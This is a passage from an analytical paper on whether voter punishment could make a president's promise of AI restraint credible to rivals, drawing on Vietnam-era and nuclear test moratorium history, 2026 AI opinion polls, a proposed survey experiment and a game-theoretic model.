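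Many of the voters who turned against Johnson also wanted him to fight harder, the opposite of what he had promised, so they were not punishing him for having gone to war. In the New Hampshire primary of March 1968, the anti-war senator Eugene McCarthy won 42% of the Democratic vote to Johnson's 49%. A survey by Philip Converse and colleagues found that McCarthy supporters who wanted a harder line against North Vietnam outnumbered those who wanted to withdraw by nearly three to two.

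The promise may still have hurt him indirectly. By 1967, most Americans told Gallup that the administration was not telling them all they should know about the war. Voters who remembered the 1964 speeches had good reason to doubt later assurances that the war was going well, so the broken promise could have made bad news more damaging. The question that would settle this is whether people would have thought better of Johnson if he had sent the same troops without promising not to, but pollsters did not ask it.

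Wilson and Johnson both gained from looking like the peaceful candidate and changed course within months of winning. A president who broke a promise of AI restraint that early would have almost a full term to show results. Johnson's experience suggests that voters would care more about those results than the promise.

### What the nuclear test moratorium committed the United States to

The pause in nuclear testing resembles a promise of AI restraint more closely than any of the wars do. It limited a weapons technology, two rivals kept to it at the same time, and either could gain by preparing new tests while the other held back.

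The American commitment was weak from the start and became weaker. In August 1958, Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began, provided that the Soviet Union did not test either. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, which released him from the offer, but he kept to it anyway. At the end of 1959 he declared the moratorium over and promised only to give notice before testing again. He later advised Kennedy to resume testing, according to Graham (1989) in *The Politics of Failure*, a history of arms control based on more than 500 opinion surveys. When Kennedy took office, the United States was still not testing, but it was bound by little more than the promise to give notice.

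Americans had never much liked the idea of stopping nuclear tests alone. In a 1955 survey, 80% wanted hydrogen bomb tests to continue, but most of those people also favoured an agreement under which all countries would stop. Only 15% wanted the United States to stop regardless. In May 1958, after Moscow proposed that all countries halt their tests, 62% of people in a Minnesota poll still wanted the next American series to go ahead. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission also opposed Eisenhower's offer. Graham cites two scholars who credit foreign rather than American opinion with winning the State Department's support for it.

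The pause became more popular once it was in place. In March 1960, 51% of Minnesotans thought it would be a poor idea to start testing again that year, and only 28% thought it would be a good one. But this was the only survey Graham found in which a majority opposed American tests, and that majority was gone by early 1961, although neither government had openly ended the pause. By then the talks had made no progress, and relations had worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. If voters can stop supporting a promise within a year even when nobody has broken the promise, a rival would be unwise to rely on their support for long.

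### Public approval before the Soviet tests

In July 1961, before any country had resumed testing, Gallup found that Americans approved of testing by two to one, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A Gallup question from that summer, reproduced by Graham, reminded people that each country had "voluntarily agreed not to conduct any tests" during the negotiations. People were therefore willing to see their own country abandon the commitment first, even when they had just read about it.

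The question also mentioned that the two sides had reached no permanent agreement, which some people may have accepted as an excuse. Others may have suspected, as Kennedy's advisers did, that the Soviet Union was already testing secretly underground. Even so, there is little sign here that voters would have punished Kennedy for ending the pause.

Kennedy held back that summer although testing would have been popular. He wanted a treaty, and he resisted military and political advisers who pressed him to resume. He also had more to fear from opinion abroad than at home. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* had predicted that most foreign peoples would expect new American tests to provoke Soviet ones and push the arms race towards war. A leader can evidently keep to restraint for his own reasons when domestic opinion favours abandoning it, but a rival would find it hard to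 know in advance that he would.

### Kennedy's two decisions to test

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and then carried out 45 tests in 65 days. One of them, at about 58 megatons, was the largest explosion anyone had produced. The government justified its decision partly by pointing to France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium and had tested its first bomb in 1960.

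Kennedy first responded by proposing, with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the three powers stop all tests in the atmosphere and rely on existing means of detecting them. Two days later, on 5 September, he ordered underground tests. In his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, he said that Soviet testing had made the tests necessary for the security of Americans and other free nations.

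Atmospheric tests were harder to justify because they would spread radioactive fallout. Kennedy explained his decision to hold them in *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, a televised White House address on 2 March 1962. He said that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret while the West negotiated in good faith, and that American scientists could not learn what they needed from underground tests alone. He admitted that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given Moscow superiority, but argued that another series might if the United States made no further progress. He also offered to cancel the American tests if the Soviet Union signed a fully effective treaty before they began in late April.

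The case for urgency had grown since the previous September, when a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past quoted the White House as calling the American stockpile "wholly adequate" for the country's defence. The two positions are compatible, since an adequate arsenal can fall behind. But voters could not check how fast it was falling behind, because the evidence was classified.

### Polls on the return to testing

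Graham's surveys and a national poll reported by Harris (1963) in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* together track opinion before and after the tests resumed.

| Date and place | Question | For testing | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1960, Minnesota | Start testing again this year? | 28% | 51% |
| September 1961, Minnesota | Approve of resuming after Russia did? | 89% | At most 11% |
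| November 1961, Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% | 32% |
| April 1962, Iowa | Resume tests in the atmosphere? | 61% | 23% |
| July 1963, United States | Approve, looking back, of the 1961 decision? | 82% | 10% |

Almost everyone accepted the first decision, but opinion on atmospheric tests was more divided. In November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium, slightly more people nationally opposed them than supported them, so not everyone accepted the excuse that the rival had moved first. Supporters outnumbered opponents by January, before Kennedy's address, and passed 60% in March.

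Few of the people who objected seem to have had a broken promise in mind. When the Iowa poll asked opponents of atmospheric tests for their reasons in November 1961, 36% feared danger, mainly from fallout, and 21% thought the tests unnecessary. Others said Russia might stop if America did, or complained of the expense. The pollsters recorded no category for going back on a commitment, and only 14% of the opponents gave a reason classed as "other". Even if all of them meant the moratorium, they would be less than 5% of the people surveyed.

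Harris's figures are consistent with this. Of the 10% who opposed the 1961 decision, most cited health or said the country already had enough bombs. Just 3% of the public answered that two wrongs don't make a right, the closest any answer came to a principle about keeping one's word. Among the large majority who approved, the most common reason by far was to stay ahead of Russia. Only 13% of the public said Kennedy had no other choice.

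That last result matters for AI because it suggests that most supporters of the tests wanted the lead, rather than seeing the tests as a regrettable reply to cheating. Soviet behaviour still made a difference, since the margin of approval was much wider in September than in July, although one of those polls was national and the other covered a single state. But voters who want their country to stay ahead may be easily persuaded that the other side has cheated.

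Three explanations for why voters didn't punish Kennedy are hard to separate: testing was popular in itself, the Soviet Union had resumed first, and he had hardly promised anything. He also had support from senior figures in both parties. According to Realtime1960s' *Truman Says Kennedy on the Right Track with Nuclear Test Policy* (1962), Truman and Herbert Hoover each endorsed the decision to resume atmospheric tests the day after Kennedy's address, and Truman said the country should never have stopped testing.

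Few people cared enough about testing to change their vote over it. In December 1961, 3% of Minnesotans named it as the problem they wanted Congress to tackle first. The next congressional elections came days after the Cuban missile crisis, so we can infer almost nothing about testing from the results. Kennedy gained little from the reversal either. Graham found that Kennedy's sharpest critics on the issue, who were mostly Republican, conservative and hawkish, thought no better of him after he did what they wanted.

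Graham goes further, concluding that public opinion helped force Kennedy to test in the atmosphere. Graham argues that Eisenhower and Kennedy weakened themselves by defending a moratorium that few voters supported, when they could have campaigned for a verified agreement that most voters wanted. The timing partly supports this, since opinion and official policy moved in the same direction that winter. But Kennedy had ignored a two-to-one majority for testing a few months earlier, and his military advisers would have pressed him to match the Soviet tests whatever the polls showed.

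### The penalty for moving first

The Soviet government broke the moratorium, and its punishment came from abroad. Edward R. Murrow, who ran the American government's overseas information agency, reported to Kennedy in his *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* that all the press comment the agency had received from outside the communist bloc was hostile to Moscow. Even Yugoslavia's official communist newspaper rejected the Soviet justification.

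The United States avoided most foreign criticism by resuming tests after the Soviet Union did. When it began its atmospheric tests in April 1962, reactions in India, Egypt and Indonesia were milder than American officials had expected. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* listed several reasons, the first being that Moscow had already broken the moratorium. Kennedy had also limited his exposure to foreign protest. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that he was in no hurry to announce the tests before the facilities were ready, since that would only have given protesters around the world longer to attack him.

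Foreign anger did not stop Khrushchev, however. He had said in 1960 that any country that broke the moratorium could expect others to be "forced to take the same road", so he must have foreseen that the Americans would follow. He apparently thought the tests were worth both the criticism and the response. A state that expected a decisive strategic advantage from AI would have even more reason to accept both.

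### What Kennedy would accept afterwards

The breakdown made Kennedy unwilling to rely on an unverified promise again. He vowed in the March 1962 address never to offer another uninspected moratorium, and he repeated in January 1963 that he would not accept an indefinite one. He argued, among other reasons, that the government of a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. The United States had dismantled much of its testing infrastructure after 1958 and struggled to restart it, while the Soviet Union had prepared in secret. A country that paused its most advanced AI work could likewise lose researchers to other projects, and would fall behind quickly if its rival had only pretended to pause.

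Voters still supported restraint. In July 1963, 73% of Americans favoured a test-ban agreement, although about a third of them attached conditions, such as inspections or Russia keeping its word. The treaty the Senate approved that September banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. Training an AI system is even harder to detect than an underground test, because it produces no seismic waves.

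## What voters want on AI restraint

Kennedy faced little punishment for resuming nuclear tests, at least partly because most Americans wanted them. Voters might be as lenient with a president who broke a promise of AI restraint if they wanted the system that the promise ruled out. In the trade and climate experiments, people's views of the policy usually mattered more than the promise. Polls from 2026 suggest that these views would hurt a president who broke a safety promise, but the polls are much less clear about a reassurance promise.

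### Support for slowing AI down

In September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 Americans about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter were content with it. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63%, although Pew also let people answer that they were not sure. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

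Some of the most striking figures depend on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the risk at 1% could honestly give that answer. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which far fewer voters, 27%, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

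Support for a complete stop depends on which other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have endorsed both. Quinnipiac instead asked people which of four options came closest to their own view. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

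These answers suggest that breaking a safety promise would be fairly risky. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About 8 in 10 people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A president who let a company release an untested system would therefore be doing something unpopular as well as breaking a promise.

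But many people attach a condition to their support for restraint, and a president could claim to have met it. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it was controllable. The agree-or-disagree format tends to produce more agreement than a choice between two options. Even those who agreed sincerely might accept a new system if the president announced that tests had shown it was controllable. Few voters could check the tests, although many would be suspicious of evidence from the developer, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

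### Slowing down or staying ahead of China

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. Several pollsters have asked Americans to weigh the same considerations. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reported a Quinnipiac question that set safety against innovation, and Fox News asked a similar question that mentioned China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) described surveys by the polling firm Change Research. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) measured how much people care about American leadership but named no tradeoff.

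| Source | When | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Business Times | September 2026 | Safety, or staying at the forefront of AI innovation | 81% safety, 14% innovation |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Swartz | April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
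| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead the world in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | Spring 2025 | How important US leadership in AI is, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |

Americans preferred caution each time they had to choose, but that does not show that they would accept falling behind. The careful option in the Fox News question left out China, so people could pick it and still expect the United States to stay ahead. The Change Research question included the risk of falling behind, and most voters still preferred stricter rules. Yet in the same firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development. Voters would like both safety and the lead, and a president who said that the new system was safe would be offering both.

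The argument about China also changes some minds. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked voters the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%. Half of the voters still preferred limits. A president who made this argument on television could expect to win some people over, but opponents would argue back, and the survey did not include opposing arguments.

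Many Americans already think China is ahead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing it, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over half of Americans saw their own country as the dominant AI power. The results differ partly because Pew let people answer that the two countries were about equal or that they were not sure. In 11 of the other countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, people tended to see China as the leader.

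These beliefs could help a president who wants to break a promise of restraint. The president in the opening example has no close rival and would take a commanding lead. But a voter who thinks China is ahead may see the new system as an attempt to catch up, and the president would have no reason to correct the mistake.

None of the questions in the table describes a decisive strategic advantage. Stricter rules might delay American companies by a few months, whereas keeping a reassurance promise could mean forgoing a system that would protect the country from nuclear attack. A voter could favour the rules and still want such a system. The people who care most about American leadership in AI are also among the most likely to want it. According to Pew, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think this leadership is extremely or very important, as do 56% of people aged 65 and over but only 26%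 of those under 30.

### Cooperating with a rival

A reassurance promise is closer to the second of two statements in an older survey experiment than to any of these poll questions. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told Americans that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, then asked how far they agreed with each statement. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

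On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and a military build-up. Their two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everybody who favoured one opposed the other. Somebody who supports cooperation is therefore about as likely as anybody else to support a military build-up. This is a problem for a reassurance promise, because people who favour cooperation might also welcome the weapon that the promise forbids. The examples of cooperation were also rather undemanding. They included joint research and common safety standards, but not refraining from building a decisive capability.

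Some respondents first read one of three short news articles, which quoted a national security official on the need to stay ahead of China, Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. Voters may want a weapon less once they understand that building it could provoke a war, and that risk is the main selfish reason to keep a reassurance promise. But the Hawking article contained the same warning and had little effect. Zhang and Dafoe estimated six effects (three articles on two statements), so it would not be very surprising if one stood out by chance.

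The respondents put the chance that the two countries could work together at 48% for making AI systems share human values, and at 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. Americans have learned much more about AI since 2019, so these figures are a poor guide to what they think now.

In the Oxford dissertation *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) uses evidence from Britain, Taiwan and Israel to argue that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country is in a technology race with an adversary. Opponents of a forbidden AI system might therefore struggle to win the argument by pointing out what it costs.

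Singer also found that Israelis responded hawkishly to Hamas attacks even when the Iron Dome missile defence system protected them from most of the physical harm. This suggests that feeling safe is not enough to make a public generous towards its rivals, or to make it insist that its government keep a promise to them after gaining a decisive lead. However, people whose country is under rocket fire have reasons for hostility that a rival in an AI agreement may not give them.

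In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2025) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China asking people whom they trusted on AI governance. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. Because of this distrust, many people on both sides would probably believe their own government if each accused the other of breaking an agreement.

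That ranking does not mean Americans trust their government very much. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and some of those people might doubt his account of Chinese cheating. Li also found that people who supported international cooperation and thought AI was good for society had more trust in a wide range of institutions, including the rival's. These people are the most likely to give China the benefit of the doubt, but perhaps few of them worry enough about AI to campaign for restraint.

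### Whether AI decides votes

A president can ignore opinions that do not affect how people vote. In the poll reported by Jain, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not list it. That 25% made up more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction. They may think that politicians can do nothing about the risk, or that it is a long way off. Either way, few of them would be likely to change their vote because a president broke a promise about AI.

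Voters who wanted to punish a president would need somebody better to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% favoured the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped on AI. This low loyalty makes it easier for either party to lose supporters over AI, but distrust of the opposition also makes it harder for the opposition to attract them.

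The parties may not stay so close on this issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If fear of AI becomes a mainly liberal concern, a Republican president who broke a safety promise could anger mainly people who would never have voted Republican.

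The midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, were the first real test of AI as a national issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), wrote that AI had become a prominent issue, which candidates in both parties had used in their campaigns, and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. In an election that went so heavily to one party, however, a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed.

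Candidates also talked mostly about harm to voters themselves, such as lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. These concerns were already widespread. A survey early in the year by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, while 41% of workers were worried about losing work or hours to AI. A voter who objects to a data centre because it affects the local power supply may not object to a secret military system in another state. The elections are therefore some evidence about safety promises but very little about promises to China.

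AI as an issue could still restrain politicians even if it decides few elections, as long as they believe it might decide theirs. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the midterms, although it would still need Trump's signature. If so, members of Congress may be responding to punishment they expect rather than punishment they have seen, and a president could do the same. But a president would probably commission private polls before breaking a promise this important.

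### An experiment on a broken AI promise

Poll questions about policy cannot show how much a promise would matter, and Zhang and Dafoe tested messages rather than promises. Researchers could measure a promise's effect with a vignette experiment that randomises whether a president promises restraint and then whether they build the system. They should also vary how large an advantage the system would bring and whether the rival is cheating.

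Respondents could read a scenario in which scientists expect AI to be able to find and disable another country's nuclear forces within a few years. The president either promises on television that the United States will never build such a system or says nothing. Two years later, the system becomes feasible, and the president either builds it or decides not to. If the president builds it, it works as planned. The president gives no reason for the decision, because the effect of an excuse would need a separate test.

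In the version with a small advantage, the system would put the United States a few months ahead, and China could still retaliate against an attack. With a decisive advantage, no country could catch up, and China could no longer retaliate. The versions also vary whether international inspectors have established that China is secretly building the same system or that it isn't. China has promised in every version not to build one, so its cheating breaks a promise whether or not the American president has made one too.

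These choices produce sixteen groups, or four for each combination of advantage and Chinese behaviour. Suppose approval of the president in one combination looked like this:

| | Did not build the system | Built the system |
|---|---|---|
| Made no promise | 50% | 58% |
| Promised not to build it | 54% | 49% |

Here the inconsistency cost is 9 points (58% minus 49%), and the policy effect is 8 points in favour of building (58% minus 50%). A president who holds back gains 4 points from having promised to. The overall loss from breaking the promise is therefore 4 + 9 − 8 = 5 points (54% minus 49%). Levy and colleagues could not divide the loss this way without a president who stayed silent.

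The researchers would need about 6,300 people, or about 390 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an inconsistency cost of 10 points in any one combination. With the same sample, they could detect a 10-point change in this cost between a small and a decisive advantage if they pooled the versions in which China complies with those in which it cheats. Detecting effects half as large would take about 25,000 people.

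If the inconsistency cost were close to zero throughout, the promise would be worthless as a commitment, and a rival would learn more from American opinion polls than from the president's speech.

A substantial audience cost that disappeared when the advantage became decisive would be more dangerous, because the promise would seem reliable until it mattered most. A president might keep several small promises for fear of punishment, and so build up a rival's confidence, even though voters would not punish breaking the big one. Alternatively, voters might object to the broken promise just as much when the advantage was decisive, but like the system so much more that the president gained support overall.

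Voters might also dislike the system even if it offered a decisive lead, perhaps because they feared an accident or a war. The polls on slowing AI down make this plausible. Voters' dislike of the system would then already restrain the president, and the promise would add to that restraint. A president who wanted to break the promise would have to change voters' minds about the system as well as explain the inconsistency.

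The versions in which China cheats would show whether voters treat a promise as conditional. An agreement would benefit most if voters punished the president heavily for breaking the promise when China complied, but little or not at all when China cheated. The president could then respond to a real violation, and China would have a reason not to commit one. If voters punished the president even when China cheated, the promise would be very firm, but China might exploit it and a sensible president would hesitate to make it. If the penalty were small even when inspectors had confirmed China's compliance, voters would offer China little protection against a broken promise.

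Researchers could repeat the experiment with a safety promise, such as one not to deploy an untested system. The polls suggest the policy effect would then be negative, at least when the advantage was small. The comparison would show whether fear of the technology still mattered to voters when they were offered a decisive lead over China.

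## Whether the penalty could outweigh a decisive AI advantage

Voters may dislike a broken promise and still fail to prevent it, if the leader expects to gain more by breaking it than voters can take away. Patell and Guest compare these gains and losses in a small mathematical model. In it, a state promises not to use a decisive strategic advantage against a rival, then decides whether to keep its word after gaining that advantage. The president in the opening example made a different promise, which was not to build the system at all.

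### Patell and Guest's model

One of the two states in the model is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained, meaning that it would gain nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive. The state knows which it is, but the rival can only guess. They then act in this order:

1. The state makes a promise and accepts a penalty, *m*, which it will pay only if it breaks the promise.
2. The rival sees the promise and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*.
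3. If there is no war, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Both sides get zero if the state does not use its advantage. If the state exploits it, the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than it would lose in a war. An aggressive state gains *V*<sub>D</sub>, the value of dominating the rival, but incurs the penalty.

Suppose each side loses 20 in a war, the rival loses 100 if it is dominated, and an aggressive state gains 60 by dominating the rival. The table shows the aggressive state's overall payoff under a small penalty and a large one.

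| What an aggressive state does | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise, so the rival attacks | −20 | −20 |
| Makes the promise and keeps it | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the promise and breaks it | 55 | −10 |

With a penalty of 5, the state does best by promising restraint and then breaking its word, but with a penalty of 70 it does best by keeping the promise, and a rival that knows this has no reason to attack. Patell and Guest show that the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>, which is 60 in this example.

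If the penalty is smaller, the rival is no safer than if it had heard no promise. It will weigh a certain loss of 20 from war against the risk of losing 100, and attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the state is aggressive. A penalty of 55 would reassure it no more than a penalty of 5. Real penalties would not be so all-or-nothing, because a rival would not know exactly how much the other side wanted the advantage.

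### Why the promise reveals nothing about intentions

In this model, restrained and aggressive states make the same promise, so the rival can't use it to tell which kind of state it faces. A restrained state makes the promise to avoid a war. An aggressive state wants to avoid war even more, because war would also end its chance to dominate the rival. Promising can't leave the aggressive state worse off than refusing, since it can always decide later to keep its word.

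In Fearon's crisis model, a rival could learn about a leader's resolve by watching the leader persist, because bluffing grew more dangerous the longer the confrontation lasted. A state that only pretends to be restrained takes no such risk, because nothing tests its promise until it has the advantage. An audience cost therefore has to change what an aggressive state does, which is harder than helping an honest state prove its honesty.

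Sunk costs work even less well. In the example, a restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive state would accept up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain 60 from dominating the rival. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would deter the restrained one first. So if a government tears down a data centre to reassure a rival, the rival should give little weight to the money lost and more to whether the government could still build the system elsewhere.

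Patell and Guest found one situation in which the promise would reveal something. An aggressive state might fear an immediate war less than it feared leaving its advantage unused and letting its rival catch up. If the penalty were also at least the value of domination plus the cost of war (80 in the example), the state would refuse to make the promise and accept the war. But this requires a larger penalty than the 60 that is normally enough to restrain an aggressive state, and it ends in war whenever the state is aggressive.

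### Changes in power and in government

Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage would make penalties less effective, which they call the power shift problem. If AI made a country many times richer, a fine that seems enormous today could become trivial. States also hold each other to their promises by threatening to withhold future cooperation, which a dominant state might no longer need. And a state's good behaviour while others can still resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't.

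They don't expect the penalty to disappear. A country that could peacefully outgrow its rivals would lose a valuable reputation if it ruled them as a tyrant instead. But they doubt that this loss, together with any punishment from voters, would be enough to make a promise credible on its own.

Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The power shift also strengthens that doubt, because voters would have less to fear from an angry rival. The experiments on backing in give some reason to expect a penalty, but their respondents judged a war in which the United States had no decisive advantage to gain.

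The other difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, is that a restrained state may not stay restrained. A new president may be more aggressive, or the same president may become more ambitious as the advantage gets closer. They calculate that a rival will hold back only if the chance of such a change is at most *c* divided by *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 20% in the example. A rival that is certain today's president is sincere could still attack because it sees a 25% chance that the next one will not be.

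The two sources of doubt add up. Suppose the rival is 90% sure that the state is restrained now, but thinks a restrained state has a 15% chance of becoming aggressive. The total chance of facing an aggressive state is then 23.5%, enough to make the rival attack.

This calculation matters only if the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government. If the penalty were 60 or more, a state that became aggressive would still keep its promise, unless its new leaders valued domination at more than 60. But audience costs are especially vulnerable to a change of government, because voters may not blame a new president for breaking a predecessor's promise. A new leader could therefore want the advantage more and face a smaller penalty for taking it.

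### What the leader gains and loses

Patell and Guest treat each state as a single actor that receives the whole benefit of the advantage and bears the whole penalty. But an audience cost falls on a leader, who receives only part of what the country gains. A penalty that is tiny compared with the country's gain might therefore still deter a president who cares mainly about staying in office.

*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) models decisions about war and peace by leaders who value being in office and consider only some of the costs that a war imposes on their country. In the model, voters are more likely to re-elect a leader who keeps the peace than one who attacks. In the simplest case, where a leader can serve one more term, the political penalty for attacking is the value of that term multiplied by the fall in the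 chance of winning it. A leader who cannot run again faces no such penalty.

To show that real leaders behave in this way, they used records of military disputes between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001.

| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one with a leader in the first of two possible terms | 0.24% |
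| Two democracies, at least one with a leader who cannot run again | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |

Two democracies were about as likely to fight as two autocracies when one of the democratic leaders could not be re-elected. This is some evidence that the fear of losing office restrains leaders, although democracies with term limits may differ in other ways that make them more warlike. The figures cover all disputes, whether or not anyone had promised to avoid them.

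Conconi and colleagues also assume that voters want peace. Voters who wanted a decisive AI advantage might reward a president for taking it, in which case elections would give the president a reason to break the promise.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows when elections would discourage a president from breaking a promise and when they would do the opposite. It uses the inconsistency cost of 12 points that Levy and colleagues estimated for backing in. The other numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

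- Each point of approval that the president loses over AI lowers the chance of re-election by one percentage point. Each point gained raises it by the same amount.
- Voters' anger at the inconsistency halves every year.
- Voters like the system forbidden by a reassurance promise enough to add 8 points of approval. They dislike the one forbidden by a safety promise enough to subtract 10. Neither feeling fades.

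If the president breaks a reassurance promise a month before the election, the inconsistency lowers the chance of re-election by 12 points and the AI system raises it by 8, a net loss of 4. If the president breaks the promise a year before the election, the inconsistency lowers the chance by only 6 points, a net gain of 2.

| Time until the election | Effect of breaking a reassurance promise | Effect of breaking a safety promise |
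|---|---|---|
| One month | −4 points | −22 points |
| One year | +2 points | −16 points |
| Two years | +5 points | −13 points |
| President cannot run again | None | None |

These figures show only the electoral effect, and a president may also want the advantage for its own sake. Suppose a second term is worth 100 to the president and the advantage is worth 15. A 22-point drop in the chance of re-election is then a loss of 22 in value, more than the advantage is worth, so the president would keep the safety promise a month before the election. The president would also narrowly choose to keep it a year before the election, but would break it two years before. The president would break the reassurance promise at any time.

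The result depends heavily on assuming that voters' gratitude for the system lasts. If that gratitude also halved every year, breaking the reassurance promise would leave the president 2 points worse off after a year and 1 point worse off after two, instead of better off. But a president who valued the advantage at 15 would still break the promise.

Elections also limit how large the penalty can be. A president with a 50% chance of re-election can lose at most 50 percentage points, however angry voters become. One with a 20% chance can lose only 20, and may hope that a dramatic success will rescue the campaign. The value a president might place on a decisive AI advantage has no similar limit. A president who believed it would end the threat of nuclear attack might value it more than a second term.

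A president who cannot run again still has to fear other punishments, such as impeachment, the anger of party colleagues who must face voters, or a damaged place in history. But that president also wins no votes by building a popular AI system, so if voters would welcome a broken reassurance promise, a final term removes one reason to break it.

Election timing seems to affect how presidents commit themselves. *Presidents on the cycle* (2016) examined 66 international crises between 1937 and 2006 and found that American presidents tied their hands more often when an election was near. This fits the idea that voters' punishment is more threatening then, although the pattern over the electoral cycle was not linear. Crises are short, so a threat made shortly before an election is usually tested before the election too. A promise of AI restraint may not be tested until years later, at a time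 the president can partly choose.

### When a modest penalty might be enough

The comparison so far has been for a certain advantage, but a president will often have to break a promise not to build a system before knowing whether it works. Suppose the advantage would be worth 60 but has a one-in-four chance of being achieved. The attempt is then worth 15 on average, so a penalty of 20 would deter it. The president would face that penalty even if the system failed, if voters found out about the project.

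A promise not to build a system may therefore be easier to enforce than a promise not to exploit it. By the time a president could exploit the system, most of the doubt about whether it works would be gone, and other states would find it harder to respond than during its development.

An advantage may also be temporary. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up or gain some other strategic advantage needs to trust a promise only until then. If that takes three years instead of thirty, the president who made the promise is more likely to still be in office and open to punishment. The country would also have more reason to protect its reputation, because it would soon need to bargain with an equal again.

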